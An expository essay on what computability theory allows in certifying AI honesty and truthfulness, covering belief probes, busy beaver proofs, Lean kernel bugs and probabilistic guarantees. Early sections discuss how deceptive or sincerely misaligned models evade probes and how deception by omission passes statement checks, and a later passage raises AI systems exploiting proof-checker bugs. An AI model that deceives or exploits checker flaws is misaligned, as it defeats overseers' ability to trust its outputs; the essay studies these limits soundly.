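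As with truthfulness, some programs are easy to certify as honest. A program that can only copy entries from its table is honest, whatever the table contains. An auditor certifying the honesty of a system that answers questions about medieval history would need to understand the system but not the history, while checking its truthfulness would require understanding both.

### What would count as a belief

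A neural network has no labelled table of beliefs, so an auditor first needs a rule for identifying them. Ren and colleagues treat a model's consistent answers to neutral questions as its beliefs. Under this rule, honesty depends only on outputs, so Rice's theorem rules out a test that works for all programs. But if a model always responds, an auditor can still ask it a fixed set of questions and compare the answers. The rule's weakness is that a model could give the same false answer to every question on a subject and count as honest, even if it represents the truth internally.

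Interpretability researchers try to read such representations directly. They often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's internal activity. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that it plays the role of a belief. The probe might instead detect whether most people would accept the statement, and its results would look the same on any test where most people are right. To tell which it detects, researchers need cases where they already know what the model believes. They can also alter the representation and see whether the model's answers and actions change as they would if its belief had changed.

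Amer and colleagues think that probes and interventions of this kind can provide evidence about particular systems, but that a detector's successes don't show that it would catch forms of deception nobody anticipated. They add that the word "deception" doesn't by itself make Rice's theorem apply. Applying the theorem requires first specifying the property and the class of programs.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) points out that standard probes look for a conflict between a model's real aims and its stated ones, so they find nothing when a model sincerely holds a harmful aim. Similarly, a perfect lie detector would not flag a false statement that a model sincerely believes, because the model is being honest. Certifying that a model is honest therefore doesn't guarantee that what it says is true.

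The paper also cites a 2025 proof by Christiano and colleagues that if someone has obfuscated a model, it is computationally infeasible to detect deceptive alignment by inspecting the model without running it. This supports Evans and colleagues' suggestion that auditors certify only types of system whose honesty is easier to establish.

Even a reliable way to read beliefs would not detect every kind of deception. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives a standard philosophical definition of deception as intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief. A system can do this without lying, for example by leaving something out. A check that compares each statement with the system's beliefs would pass a salesbot that truthfully lists a car's good features but never mentions its faulty brakes. To detect this deception, an auditor would also need to know what the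 system intends its listener to conclude.

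## Do limits on time, length or subject remove the obstacle?

The theorems concern classes of questions with no upper limit, in which programs may run for any length of time and sentences may be about all the whole numbers. A builder can often make such a class decidable by imposing a limit, but the system then takes a long time to answer, can no longer answer some questions, or both.

### Deadlines

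Whether a program halts within T steps is decidable, because a system can run the program for T steps and check whether it has halted. This takes a long time if T is large, and a large T can be easy to write down. A limit of 10²⁷ steps can be written in only 90 binary digits, but running a program for that many steps takes about 32 billion years at a billion steps a second.

The problem has no general shortcut. If we write T in binary, it is EXPTIME-complete. This means a program can solve it in time exponential in the length of the question, and we can quickly translate every other problem solvable in exponential time into it.

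The proof that exponential time is necessary is Turing's argument with a time limit added. It assumes that H always answers correctly, in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. A program D takes the text of another program, n characters long, and asks H whether that program halts on its own text within 2ⁿ steps. D loops forever if H answers yes, and stops if H answers no. Since 2ⁿ has only n + 1 binary digits, the question is short, and H answers it in far fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough. We can make D's text long enough by adding comments. When D runs on its own text, it therefore gets H's answer with time to stop within 2ⁿ steps if the answer is no. D does the opposite of what H answered, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

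This result depends on no unproved assumption, unlike the NP-hardness results about checking neural networks. Panigrahy and Sharan's program with a deadline places a similar burden on systems that may abstain.

A deadline also changes the question from whether a program halts to whether it halts within T steps. A program still running after T steps may halt later, and no program can calculate a long enough T in every case, as with search times for proofs.

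### Finite machines

Turing's theorem is about machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A language model has fixed numerical precision and a context window that limits how much text it can consider at once. Some people conclude that undecidability theorems are irrelevant to real AI systems.

The argument is correct, though limited. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a window of 128,000 tokens. It always picks the most probable next token, and when the window is full it drops the oldest one. What it does next depends only on the window's contents, and there are about 10^640,000 possible windows. If the model generates more tokens than that without stopping, some window must have occurred twice. The model will repeat whatever it did after the first occurrence, so it will never stop. Running the model for that many tokens would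 therefore settle whether it ever stops, which makes the question decidable.

But nobody can use this method, because there are too many windows to check. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had checked a trillion windows a second since the Big Bang, they would have checked about 10^110 by now. There are about that many possible prompts of just 22 tokens. A system that can save files and run programs has even more states to check, because its memory includes the computer's. For a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the number of possible states has about 39 billion digits.

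An auditor may still be able to prove something about all the windows at once, but having only finitely many windows doesn't make such a proof easier to find.

A more basic problem with relying on finiteness is that we can know everything a machine will print without knowing whether it is true. The sentence "Every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes" fits in a small context window, but it is about infinitely many numbers. Only finitely many sentences fit in the window, so a table of the right answers exists, but someone would still have to work out those answers.

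### Simple sentences

A builder could instead restrict the form of the sentences. The quantifiers of arithmetic are the phrases "for every number" and "there is a number". A quantifier is bounded if it has a limit, as in "for every number below 1,000". The arithmetical hierarchy classifies sentences of arithmetic by how many times their unbounded quantifiers alternate between the two kinds.

| Form of sentence | Example | What a program can do |
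|---|---|---|
| Bounded quantifiers only | Every even number from 4 to 10¹⁸ is a sum of two primes | Settle every sentence |
| There is an x such that … | Program P halts | Confirm every true sentence |
| For every x, … | Goldbach's conjecture | Refute every false sentence |
| For every x there is a y such that … | Program P halts on every input | Neither, in general |

Tarski's theorem rules out a formula that defines truth for all of arithmetic. But as Mercier and colleagues note, Peano arithmetic can define truth for the sentences of any fixed level of the hierarchy. The liar sentence causes no contradiction at a fixed level. Suppose the formula T defines truth for sentences that begin with "there is" and have three alternating quantifiers. T has that form itself, so the sentence "T does not hold of this sentence" begins with "for every" instead. T does not cover sentences of that form,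 so it can fail to apply to this one even if it is true.

These definitions let a builder specify exactly what a right answer is, but above the lowest level they don't provide a way to find it. Mercier and colleagues want to assign sentences of arithmetic probabilities that a program can calculate. Restricting the language level by level achieves this only for sentences with bounded quantifiers, a restriction they call "draconian". It excludes Goldbach's conjecture and every claim that a program runs forever. Even for the remaining sentences, the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of digits in the bounds, as it does with deadlines.

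### Decidable subjects

Some subjects are decidable with all their quantifiers intact. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger proved this for the theory of the whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, which is now called Presburger arithmetic. His method removes the quantifiers one at a time. Consider this sentence:

> For every y there is an x such that y = x + x or y = x + x + 1.

The part that begins "there is an x" is true exactly when y or y − 1 is divisible by 2, so we can replace it with that condition, which removes x. Whether the condition holds depends only on the remainder when we divide y by 2, so it's enough to check y = 0 and y = 1. It holds for both, so the sentence is true.

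Tarski's method for the real numbers with addition and multiplication also removes quantifiers. For example, "there is an x such that x² + bx + c = 0" becomes "b² is at least 4c".

A system that uses one of these methods is total and truthful within its subject, which is the strongest promise a builder can make, but it may take a very long time to answer. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that there is a constant c such that, for every method of deciding Presburger arithmetic and every large enough n, some sentence of length n takes more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps. If cn is 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸ steps. For the real numbers they proved a lower bound of 2^(cn), which holds even without multiplication. Many useful sentences are quick to decide, but a builder who promises to answer every sentence must also answer these worst cases.

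Presburger arithmetic also can't express much. It can state that a number is even, but not that a number is prime, so a system restricted to it can't be asked about Goldbach's conjecture.

### From five states to 748

Small Turing machines show what these limits can and can't achieve. The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps an n-state machine can take before halting when started on a blank tape. Anyone who knows S(n) can decide whether an n-state machine halts from a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps. Since no program can decide this for machines of every size, no program can calculate S(n) for every n. But for any particular n there are only finitely many machines, and someone may be able to work out S(n).

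The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963 Tibor Radó, who had invented the problem the year before, described the four-state case as "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof for that case twenty years later. He had examined printouts of the last few machines by hand until he was satisfied that they never halt. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove that this was the maximum.

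Blanchard and colleagues proved it in 2024. The instruction table of a five-state machine can be filled in about 16.7 trillion ways. They reduced these to about 181 million by filling in an entry only when a running machine needed it, and by counting machines that differ only in the names of their states as one. Most of the proofs that a machine never halts rely on a set of situations (the contents of the tape, the machine's position on it and its state). The set includes the starting situation, each step from a situation in the set leads to another one in the set, and the machine doesn't halt in any of them. A simple program can check these three properties, so the set serves as a certificate that the machine never halts.

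At first the collaborators guarded against mistakes by having a second person rewrite every program independently. In the spring of 2024 a contributor known as mxdys replaced the programs and their rewrites with a single proof in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. Coq goes through every machine as it checks the proof, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Someone who trusts Coq needs to read only one file of 121 lines, which contains the theorem and the definitions it uses. The proof adds one axiom to Coq's logic, that two functions are equal if they agree on every input.

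We may never find the next value. One six-state machine, nicknamed Antihydra, in effect starts from 8 and repeatedly replaces x with 3x/2 if x is even and with (3x − 1)/2 if it is odd. It halts if at some point there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If the odd and even numbers come up as irregularly as they seem to, the chance that it ever halts is less than one in 10^224,000,000. But as of September 2025 nobody had proved that it runs forever, so a system that answers only with a certificate would have had to abstain.

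The standard axioms of mathematics can't determine the value of S for machines with enough states. Blanchard and colleagues describe a machine with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but by Gödel's second theorem ZF can't prove this. ZF therefore can't prove the value of S(748) either, because tracing the machine for that many steps would then prove that it never halts, and so that ZF is consistent. A version with 432 states was awaiting verification in 2025, and Aaronson conjectures that ZF can't prove even the value of S(20).

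*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) describes an earlier machine of this type, with 7,910 states. The paper makes the slightly stronger claim that ZFC (ZF plus the axiom of choice) can prove neither that the machine runs forever nor that it halts. This requires a stronger assumption than the consistency of ZFC, because a consistent theory can still prove, falsely, that a machine halts when it actually runs forever.

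*The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) gives a more direct construction, in which a machine goes through the theorems of a theory and stops if it finds the theorem "this machine never stops". If the theory is consistent, the machine runs forever, but the theory can't prove that it does, for the same reason it can't prove its own Gödel sentence.

A table of the right answers for all 748-state machines must exist, but if ZF is consistent, it can't prove any such table entirely correct.

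### Answers that come with proofs

An AI system that answers only when it has a checked proof, and otherwise abstains, gives only true answers if its axioms are true and its checker is correct. It needs no limit on subject to guarantee this.

Until 2026, such a system would have had little to offer beyond what mathematicians already knew. On October 6 of that year, OpenAI released 722 papers, written by an unreleased model, on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The three withdrawn papers had a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code, as Xena points out. OpenAI had warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might have problems, in a note quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). Three cases are too few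 to compare error rates with and without Lean proofs, but a proof checker reliably catches sign errors.

OpenAI's November 24 result on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its frequencies, shows how checking works in practice. The usual algorithm needs about N log N operations for N samples. OpenAI proved that the minimum in a standard model of computation is about N times the square root of log N. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, reports that the Lean code covers the proof that this many operations are both sufficient and necessary, but omits a corollary about multiplying polynomials.

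Within a day, a blogger called Ikesan had rebuilt the proof, which took about four hours on a desktop-class Apple chip. Ikesan found no gaps or added axioms, and confirmed that the check rejected a version of the theorem deliberately altered to have the wrong exponent. The final replay used Lean's standard kernel, so it would not have exposed a bug in that kernel.

Larger proofs are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it and succeeded only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. People without such a machine have to take someone else's word that the proof passes.

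Even when a proof passes the check, people still have to trust the axioms, the checker's code, and the match between the formal statement and what they take it to mean. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny demonstrates a failure of each with small Lean files that all compile without an error. Most of them appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Two use an added axiom or a placeholder in place of a proof, and listing the axioms exposes them. One skips the kernel, so only a fresh check catches it. Three rely on misleading definitions and pass every automatic check, so only someone who reads the definitions will notice the problem.

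### The axioms

The best-known failure of an axiom occurred in Gottlob Frege's system for deriving arithmetic from logic. In 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege that the system was inconsistent. One of its axioms allowed a set of all the sets that are not members of themselves, and a diagonal argument shows that such a set is a member of itself if and only if it is not. Frege had spent years on the system, and neither he nor anyone else had noticed the contradiction.

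Most proofs in Lean rest on three standard axioms, and no one has found a contradiction in them. The more practical danger is that an AI system adds an axiom to make its task easier. Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind any theorem, so an added axiom is easy to detect if someone runs the command and understands the list.

The list of axioms a theorem rests on can change even when its written proof doesn't. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem about even numbers that rests on two axioms in one release of Lean. In the next release it also rests on the axiom of choice, because Lean finds a different proof of a routine step. The theorem means the same as before, and the change is harmless for anyone who accepts all three standard axioms. But a builder who had promised to avoid the axiom of choice would break that promise by updating Lean.

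### The checker

The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 is the clearest recorded failure of a checker. Lean's creator explains the bug behind it in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). When the kernel processed certain nested definitions, it built a simplified version and checked that instead. The simplified version left out any part of the definition that nothing else mentioned, so the kernel never checked that part. Someone who put an invalid expression there could prove a contradiction, and therefore any statement.

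The second checker, nanoda, did examine that part, but an unrelated bug of its own let the invalid expression through. Nanoda's developers had already fixed the bug when the false proof appeared. The proof passed only because Kumar had used a week-old version.

Paulson wrote two days after the discovery that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura soon had several such cases, because an AI system specialised in cybersecurity found more bugs in Lean's kernel after the incident and nanoda caught all of them. The system found these bugs by deliberately searching for them, not through false proofs in circulation, so Paulson's remark may still hold for errors that arise by accident. But the deliberate search is the better test of how much a second checker helps against a system that might look for bugs to exploit.

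Paulson mainly recommends keeping the kernel small. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for recursive definitions, and the Collatz bug was in those rules. Other proof assistants, such as HOL Light, derive these definitions outside the kernel from a few simple axioms, so a mistake in the derivation can't produce a false theorem. This approach takes more work.

Lean's developers have instead proved a checker correct. Claude wrote con-leche, a kernel for Lean, along with a proof that everything it accepts is consistent if set theory is. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks Lean's main library of 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds. The compiler used to build con-leche could still contain a bug, so there is also a version in another programming language with a different compiler. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so the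 proof gives less assurance than it seems to someone who completely distrusts that kernel. Still, a bug that allowed a false proof of this particular theorem would be a strange coincidence.

Software outside the kernel can also mislead users. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows Lean displaying its usual checkmarks next to a nonsensical proof a few lines long. The function that extracts part of a string had a bug that appeared when the requested position was extremely large. The kernel's logic was not at fault, but a user who relied on the checkmarks would have accepted the invalid proof.

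Some people worry that an AI system under pressure to produce a proof might exploit such a bug on its own initiative. Breitner (2026), who created con-leche with Claude, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he hasn't seen an AI agent do this without explicit instructions. The bugs are rare, and developers fixed the Collatz one within an hour of the report. The third point of trust has failed much more often.

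### The statement

Lean's whole numbers include 0, and subtracting one from another never gives a result below 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. People make mistakes with both conventions. Xena gives a natural-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all whole numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is false in Lean because a, b and c can all be 0.

That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody will be able to prove the statement and someone will eventually ask why. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the faulty statement can be proved. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made such a mistake. His version of Goldbach's conjecture in effect asks for two primes whose sum, minus the target number, is 0. In Lean's subtraction, 6 − 20 is also 0, so 3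 and 3 work for every even target from 6 upwards. All six kernels he tried correctly accepted the proof, because the formal statement is true.

Mistakes like these are common even among experts who are trying to avoid them. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems from a leading journal that were translated into Lean by hand and reviewed. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the translations, and in seven other cases they found that the published theorem itself lacked an assumption it needed. The paper also reports that a public collection of 3,604 formal conjectures has had 511 corrections of this kind, about one for every seven statements.

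*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of tests for AI provers, found statements whose assumptions contradict one another, so anything can be proved from them. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) lists misplaced brackets, wrong quantifiers, and errors that were already in the source, such as typos copied from one paper to the next.

Sometimes the formal statement is correct but is not the one people have in mind. Of about 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves the conjecture, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it does. When Artificial Wasteland reviewed the 26 Lean files behind its own pages, every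 file passed six kernels, yet 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files prove.

The Fourier result can be misread in a similar way. Its model counts only additions of weighted values and ignores the time a computer spends moving data. Maier estimates that for a million samples even a perfect implementation would save at most a factor of four or five, before counting constant factors that may be large. It would be false to say that OpenAI has made the Fourier transform faster on your phone, even though the theorem is true.

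How hard it is to check a statement depends on the length of its definitions and very little on the length of its proof. The statement of the busy beaver theorem needs 121 lines, and Maier describes the Fourier statement as short and readable. By contrast, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom proved in Lean in 2026, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This is decent evidence against mistakes that make a statement false, but not against mistakes that make it too easy to prove.

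Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can solve this problem in general. A faithful translation requires resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, and they prove that this is harder than the halting problem and lies above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Like Rice's theorem, the result concerns a general method, in this case one that works for all texts. A person can still read one statement carefully or ask the author what an ambiguous sentence means. The models that audited the 50 journal theorems were fallible but useful, and nobody had found another mistake in those statements by the time the paper appeared.

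A famous theorem has many careful readers, and its statement needs checking only once. But a system that answers everyday questions would have to translate each one into a formal sentence before looking for a proof. If a user asks whether a program will crash, the system chooses the formal definition of "crash", and the user is unlikely to read it. The proof guarantees the answer to the formal question, but the user has to trust that the system translated their question correctly.

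## Do probabilistic guarantees escape the theorems?

Most everyday questions have no formal translation, let alone a proof, so a builder may have to settle for answers that are probably right. The probability could come from random choices inside the system, the mix of questions users ask, or the confidence levels the system assigns to its own statements. The theorems limit each kind of guarantee differently.

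### Random choices

Turing's proof builds a program that does the opposite of whatever H answers. Suppose H makes random choices, as a language model in effect does when it samples its words. The opposing program then can't determine H's answer in advance, so randomness might seem to exempt H from the proof.

Letting a program flip coins doesn't help if each question has only one right answer. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that an ordinary program can compute anything that a coin-flipping program can. Suppose a coin-flipping program answers every halting question correctly with probability above 1/2. An ordinary program could simulate it for both outcomes of the first flip, then for all four outcomes of the first two flips, and so on, until outcomes with a total probability above 1/2 have led to the same answer. That answer must be the right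 one, so the ordinary program would decide halting, which is impossible.

A much lower chance of success doesn't help either. If a program has a 1% chance of getting the whole infinite series of answers right, then there is some finite sequence of coin flips after which its chance is above 1/2. Someone could write that sequence into the program and apply the same argument.

Coin flips can help when a task has many acceptable solutions. Levin's *Forbidden Information* gives the example of producing long strings that nobody can compress to half their length. An ordinary program fails at this because the program is a short description of any long string it produces. Flipping a coin for each character almost always works, since there are far fewer short programs than long strings.

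Completing Peano arithmetic is also a task with many solutions, since any consistent completion will do. Levin describes an artificial theory that no deterministic program can complete consistently, although choosing one axiom at random from each of a series of pairs does so with probability 99%. For Peano arithmetic, however, every coin-flipping program has zero probability of producing a consistent completion.

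The consistent guessing problem helps to explain why. Let C be a guesser that flips coins and always answers "accepts" or "rejects". Let E be a program that works through C's possible coin flips on the question of what E does, until the flips leading to one answer have a total probability above 0.4. E then does the opposite of that answer. The search always ends because the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. E therefore halts, and C is wrong about it with probability above 0.4. The same argument works with 0.499 in place of 0.4, so C can't do much better than a coin toss on every program.

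Levin wanted to rule out methods other than computation and random choice. He took a problem equivalent to consistent guessing and proved that anything that answers all its questions of a certain length contains nearly all the information in the opening digits of one specific infinite sequence. Computation and random choice can add little to the information one has about a specific sequence, and Levin proposes as a postulate that the same is true of every physical process. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) concludes that, if the postulate is true, no physical process could produce a completion of Peano arithmetic.

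That would cover an AI system connected to the internet, and human mathematicians too. Like the Church–Turing thesis, the postulate is not a theorem. Levin quotes Gödel's suggestion that mathematicians might settle every clearly posed question by finding new axioms that become evident to them. Anyone who shares this hope has a reason to reject the postulate.

Coin flips also add nothing to a system that may abstain but must never be wrong. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, point out that a deterministic program can search through all the possible coin results of such a system and give any answer it finds, since none of them is false.

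### Deciding halting for almost all programs

A builder might accept failure on a small share of questions. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, show that the halting problem can then be easy, at least for one common type of Turing machine.

The tape of these machines has a left end. A machine that tries to move left from the first cell falls off the tape and its run ends, which Hamkins and Miasnikov count as not halting. A machine with n states has 2n instructions, each specifying a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next state. There are (4(n + 1))²ⁿ such machines, all weighted equally.

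Hamkins and Miasnikov's method for the halting problem runs a Turing machine until it halts, falls off the tape or returns to a state it has already been in. In the first two cases the method answers whether the machine halts, and in the third we can let it abstain. It is never wrong, and it needs at most n steps for a machine with n states. They prove that the share of n-state machines it answers about approaches 100% as n grows.

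This happens because a machine with many states nearly always spends its first steps in states it has not used before. In an unused state, half of all machines move left and half move right, so the machine's position behaves like a random walk. Half of all machines fall off the left end of the tape at the first step. George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a random walk eventually reaches the left end with probability 1.

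This system is truthful and hardly ever abstains, but that means little because nearly all the machines it answers about fall off the tape before they calculate anything of interest. The share of machines it answers about also grows slowly, and by a rough calculation reaches 99% only when the machines have tens of millions of states.

The proof doesn't work if the tape is infinite in both directions, and Bienvenu and colleagues still listed that case as open in 2015. Hamkins and Miasnikov note that about 13.5% of large machines have no instruction that leads to halting, so a system can at least answer "runs forever" for those machines.

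### Why the coding of programs matters

The choice of programming language doesn't matter for most theorems about computability, but it greatly affects the share of programs that are hard. Hamkins and Miasnikov illustrate this with C++. Almost all texts contain syntax errors, so if every text counts as a program, almost every program does nothing. A system that recognised syntax errors would then have almost complete coverage without analysing any working program.

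Bienvenu and colleagues rule out such languages by requiring that the language not waste space. Roughly, this means that a program from any other language can be translated into it by adding at most a fixed number of bits. If the translation adds 10 bits, the programs translated from another language make up about one in 1,000 of the programs of each length. Hard programs therefore keep a fixed share as programs get longer, so broken programs can't come to make up nearly all of them.

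In a language like this, no program's error rate on halting questions, counting abstentions as errors, can approach zero as the questions get longer. Schindelhauer and Jakoby proved results of this kind earlier, under more technical conditions on the language. Bienvenu and colleagues show that the limit also holds for programs that use coin flips.

The proof uses K, the number of programs of up to n bits that halt. Anyone who knows K can run all programs of up to n bits until K of them have stopped, see what each one outputs, and write down a string that none of them outputs. So K must contain about n bits of information. If it contained much less, a program of fewer than n bits could calculate K and then output that string, which is a contradiction.

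Suppose a system's error rate on these programs is one in a million. Counting its "halts" answers gives K to within about a millionth of the total number of programs. Specifying the correction then takes about 20 fewer bits than specifying K from nothing. If the error rate could fall without limit, this difference would grow without limit, and K would contain much less than n bits of information after all.

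The theorem does not specify the lowest possible error rate, which might be one in ten or one in a trillion. It also concerns increasingly long programs. When the distribution of questions is fixed, most of the probability falls on a finite number of them, which is why Suzuki and colleagues could make the probability of error as small as they liked.

Systems that may abstain but must never be wrong face a stricter limit. Bienvenu and colleagues, following a proof by Nancy Lynch, show that all such systems must abstain on at least the same fixed share of programs at every sufficiently large program length.

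The proof again uses strings that cannot be compressed to half their length. Nearly all long strings have this property, but a truthful system can identify only finitely many of them. If it could identify arbitrarily long ones, the instruction "find a string of more than N bits that the system calls incompressible" would produce such a string. For large N this instruction is far shorter than N/2 bits, so the string would be compressible and the system would be wrong. So the system must abstain on almost every long string. Each question about whether a string is compressible translates into a halting question of about the same length, and the resulting questions make up a fixed share of all halting questions.

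A truthful system also had to abstain about half the time or more on questions about Post's set S, but Post built S for that purpose. People might actually ask whether a file can be compressed to half its size.

### Probabilities for every sentence

A system could give a sentence a probability instead of asserting or denying it. Gaifman and Snir's assignment gives every arithmetical truth probability 1, but Tarski's theorem implies that no formula can define this assignment. Mercier and colleagues therefore consider a weaker requirement, based on proof instead of truth. Every theorem of Peano arithmetic must have probability 1, and if Peano arithmetic proves that two sentences can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true must be the sum of their probabilities. Sentences that Peano arithmetic neither proves nor disproves can have probabilities between 0 and 1.

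Arithmetic can define an assignment that meets this requirement. One example uses a machine like the one Rogers imagined, which accepts sentences provisionally and drops any that cause a conflict. The assignment gives probability 1 to the sentences the machine ends up accepting and 0 to all others. Evidence cannot change probabilities of 0 or 1, so Mercier and colleagues average several such assignments, each built from different starting assumptions about the world.

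However, no program can calculate an assignment that meets the requirement. If one could, a program could also go through the sentences one by one, accepting each sentence or its negation. At least one of the two always has a positive probability together with what has already been accepted, and a close enough approximation will reveal one that does. The accepted sentences would form a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic that a program can list, which Rosser's theorem rules out.

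A program can still produce a series of estimates that approaches the right probability, but the user never finds out how close the latest estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues contrast this with ordinary statistics, where estimates also become exact only in the limit, but researchers know roughly how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows. Because the program's estimates come with no such rate, Mercier and colleagues judge them useless in practice.

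The requirement makes the system certain of every theorem, including those whose shortest proofs would fill a library, which is far beyond any mathematician. Mercier and colleagues suggest studying systems that only have to be certain of B once they have learned both A and "if A, then B". They leave open what such a system could do.

### A system that describes its own probabilities

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a language can come very close to describing its own probabilities, even though Tarski's theorem prevents it from defining its own truth. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the result a "loophole" in the theorem.

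Let P(A) be the probability that the system gives to a sentence A. The system's language includes a symbol for P, so it can express claims about its own probabilities. As *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains, the system must satisfy the following principle for every sentence A and all fractions a and b:

> If a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

In other words, whenever the probability the system assigns to a sentence lies strictly between two fractions, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. Let G be the sentence "The system's probability for G is below 0.5".

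- Suppose P(G) is above 0.5. By the principle, the system is certain that P(G) is above 0.5, so it is certain that G is false. Then P(G) is 0, which is a contradiction.
- Suppose P(G) is below 0.5. The system is then certain that P(G) is below 0.5, which is what G claims. Then P(G) is 1, which is also a contradiction.

So P(G) must be exactly 0.5, which makes G false, since 0.5 is not below 0.5. If the system could be certain that P(G) is exactly 0.5, it would deduce that G is false and lower P(G) to 0, and the contradiction would return. But the principle only makes it certain that P(G) is within any given margin of 0.5, however small, such as between 0.4999 and 0.5001. The system gives a probability of 0.5 to P(G) being slightly below 0.5. This matches its probability for G, so there is no contradiction.

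The error in the system's description of itself is smaller than any positive fraction, but it can still make the system certain of something false. Let G′ be the sentence "P(G′) is below 1", where P(G′) is the probability the system gives to G′. If P(G′) were below 1, the system would be certain of that, and therefore certain of G′, so P(G′) would be 1. This is a contradiction, so P(G′) is 1 and G′ is false. A system that asserted every sentence to which it gives probability 1 would therefore assert a falsehood. The builder could avoid this by having the system abstain on claims about its own probabilities that leave no margin for error.

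The system also can't be certain that the principle holds for all sentences, because that certainty would lead to a contradiction, as the *Walkthrough* notes. Similarly, theories can't prove their own soundness.

The proof that such a P exists gives no algorithm for calculating it. For each way of assigning probabilities, the proof considers all the assignments that correctly describe it in the sense of the principle. A theorem from topology then guarantees that at least one assignment correctly describes itself. No algorithm could calculate P if the underlying theory includes Peano arithmetic, because P gives every theorem probability 1, and Mercier and colleagues proved that no assignment that does this consistently can be calculated.

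### Logical induction

A program can assign a probability to every sentence if the requirements only have to hold in the limit. The logical inductor, an algorithm from 2016, does this by simulating a market. It treats each sentence as a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. The share's price is the sentence's probability, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%.

Every day the algorithm runs more simulated traders, each a program that trades shares according to some strategy. It sets the prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices persistently failed to reflect a pattern that an efficient program could detect, some trader would exploit it, so the prices have to adjust.

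For example, suppose the algorithm prices shares in the sentences "the nth digit of π is a 7" for larger and larger n. Distant digits take a long time to calculate, but about a tenth of the known digits are 7s, and no efficient strategy seems to predict them better than that frequency does. If the algorithm kept pricing the shares at 5 cents, a trader could buy them all and roughly double its money. The prices therefore settle near 10 cents long before the algorithm has time to calculate the digits.

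Over time, the price of every provable sentence approaches one dollar and that of every refutable sentence approaches zero. Prices of sentences that the theory leaves undecided approach limits strictly between the two. The algorithm also learns to estimate its own prices. For sentences of the form "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents", its prices approach 50 cents, much like P(G) above.

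None of this conflicts with Mercier and colleagues' theorem. A program calculates each day's prices, but no program can calculate the limits they approach. On any given day, a sentence may have a higher price than another sentence that follows from it. The guarantees also allow any finite number of badly wrong prices. A user who asks about Goldbach's conjecture today gets a price, with no bound on how far it is from its limit. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

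Logical induction shows that the theorems allow reasonable probabilities about mathematics. Its accuracy holds over long series of questions, so it doesn't conflict with Panigrahy and Sharan's calibration theorem, which applies to each question separately.

### Guarantees for language models

In 2024 Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed conformal factuality, a statistical guarantee that a builder can compute today for a language model. A program splits the model's answer into separate claims, gives each claim a confidence score, and deletes every claim that scores below a cut-off. The method chooses the cut-off using n calibration questions for which the builder knows the right answers.

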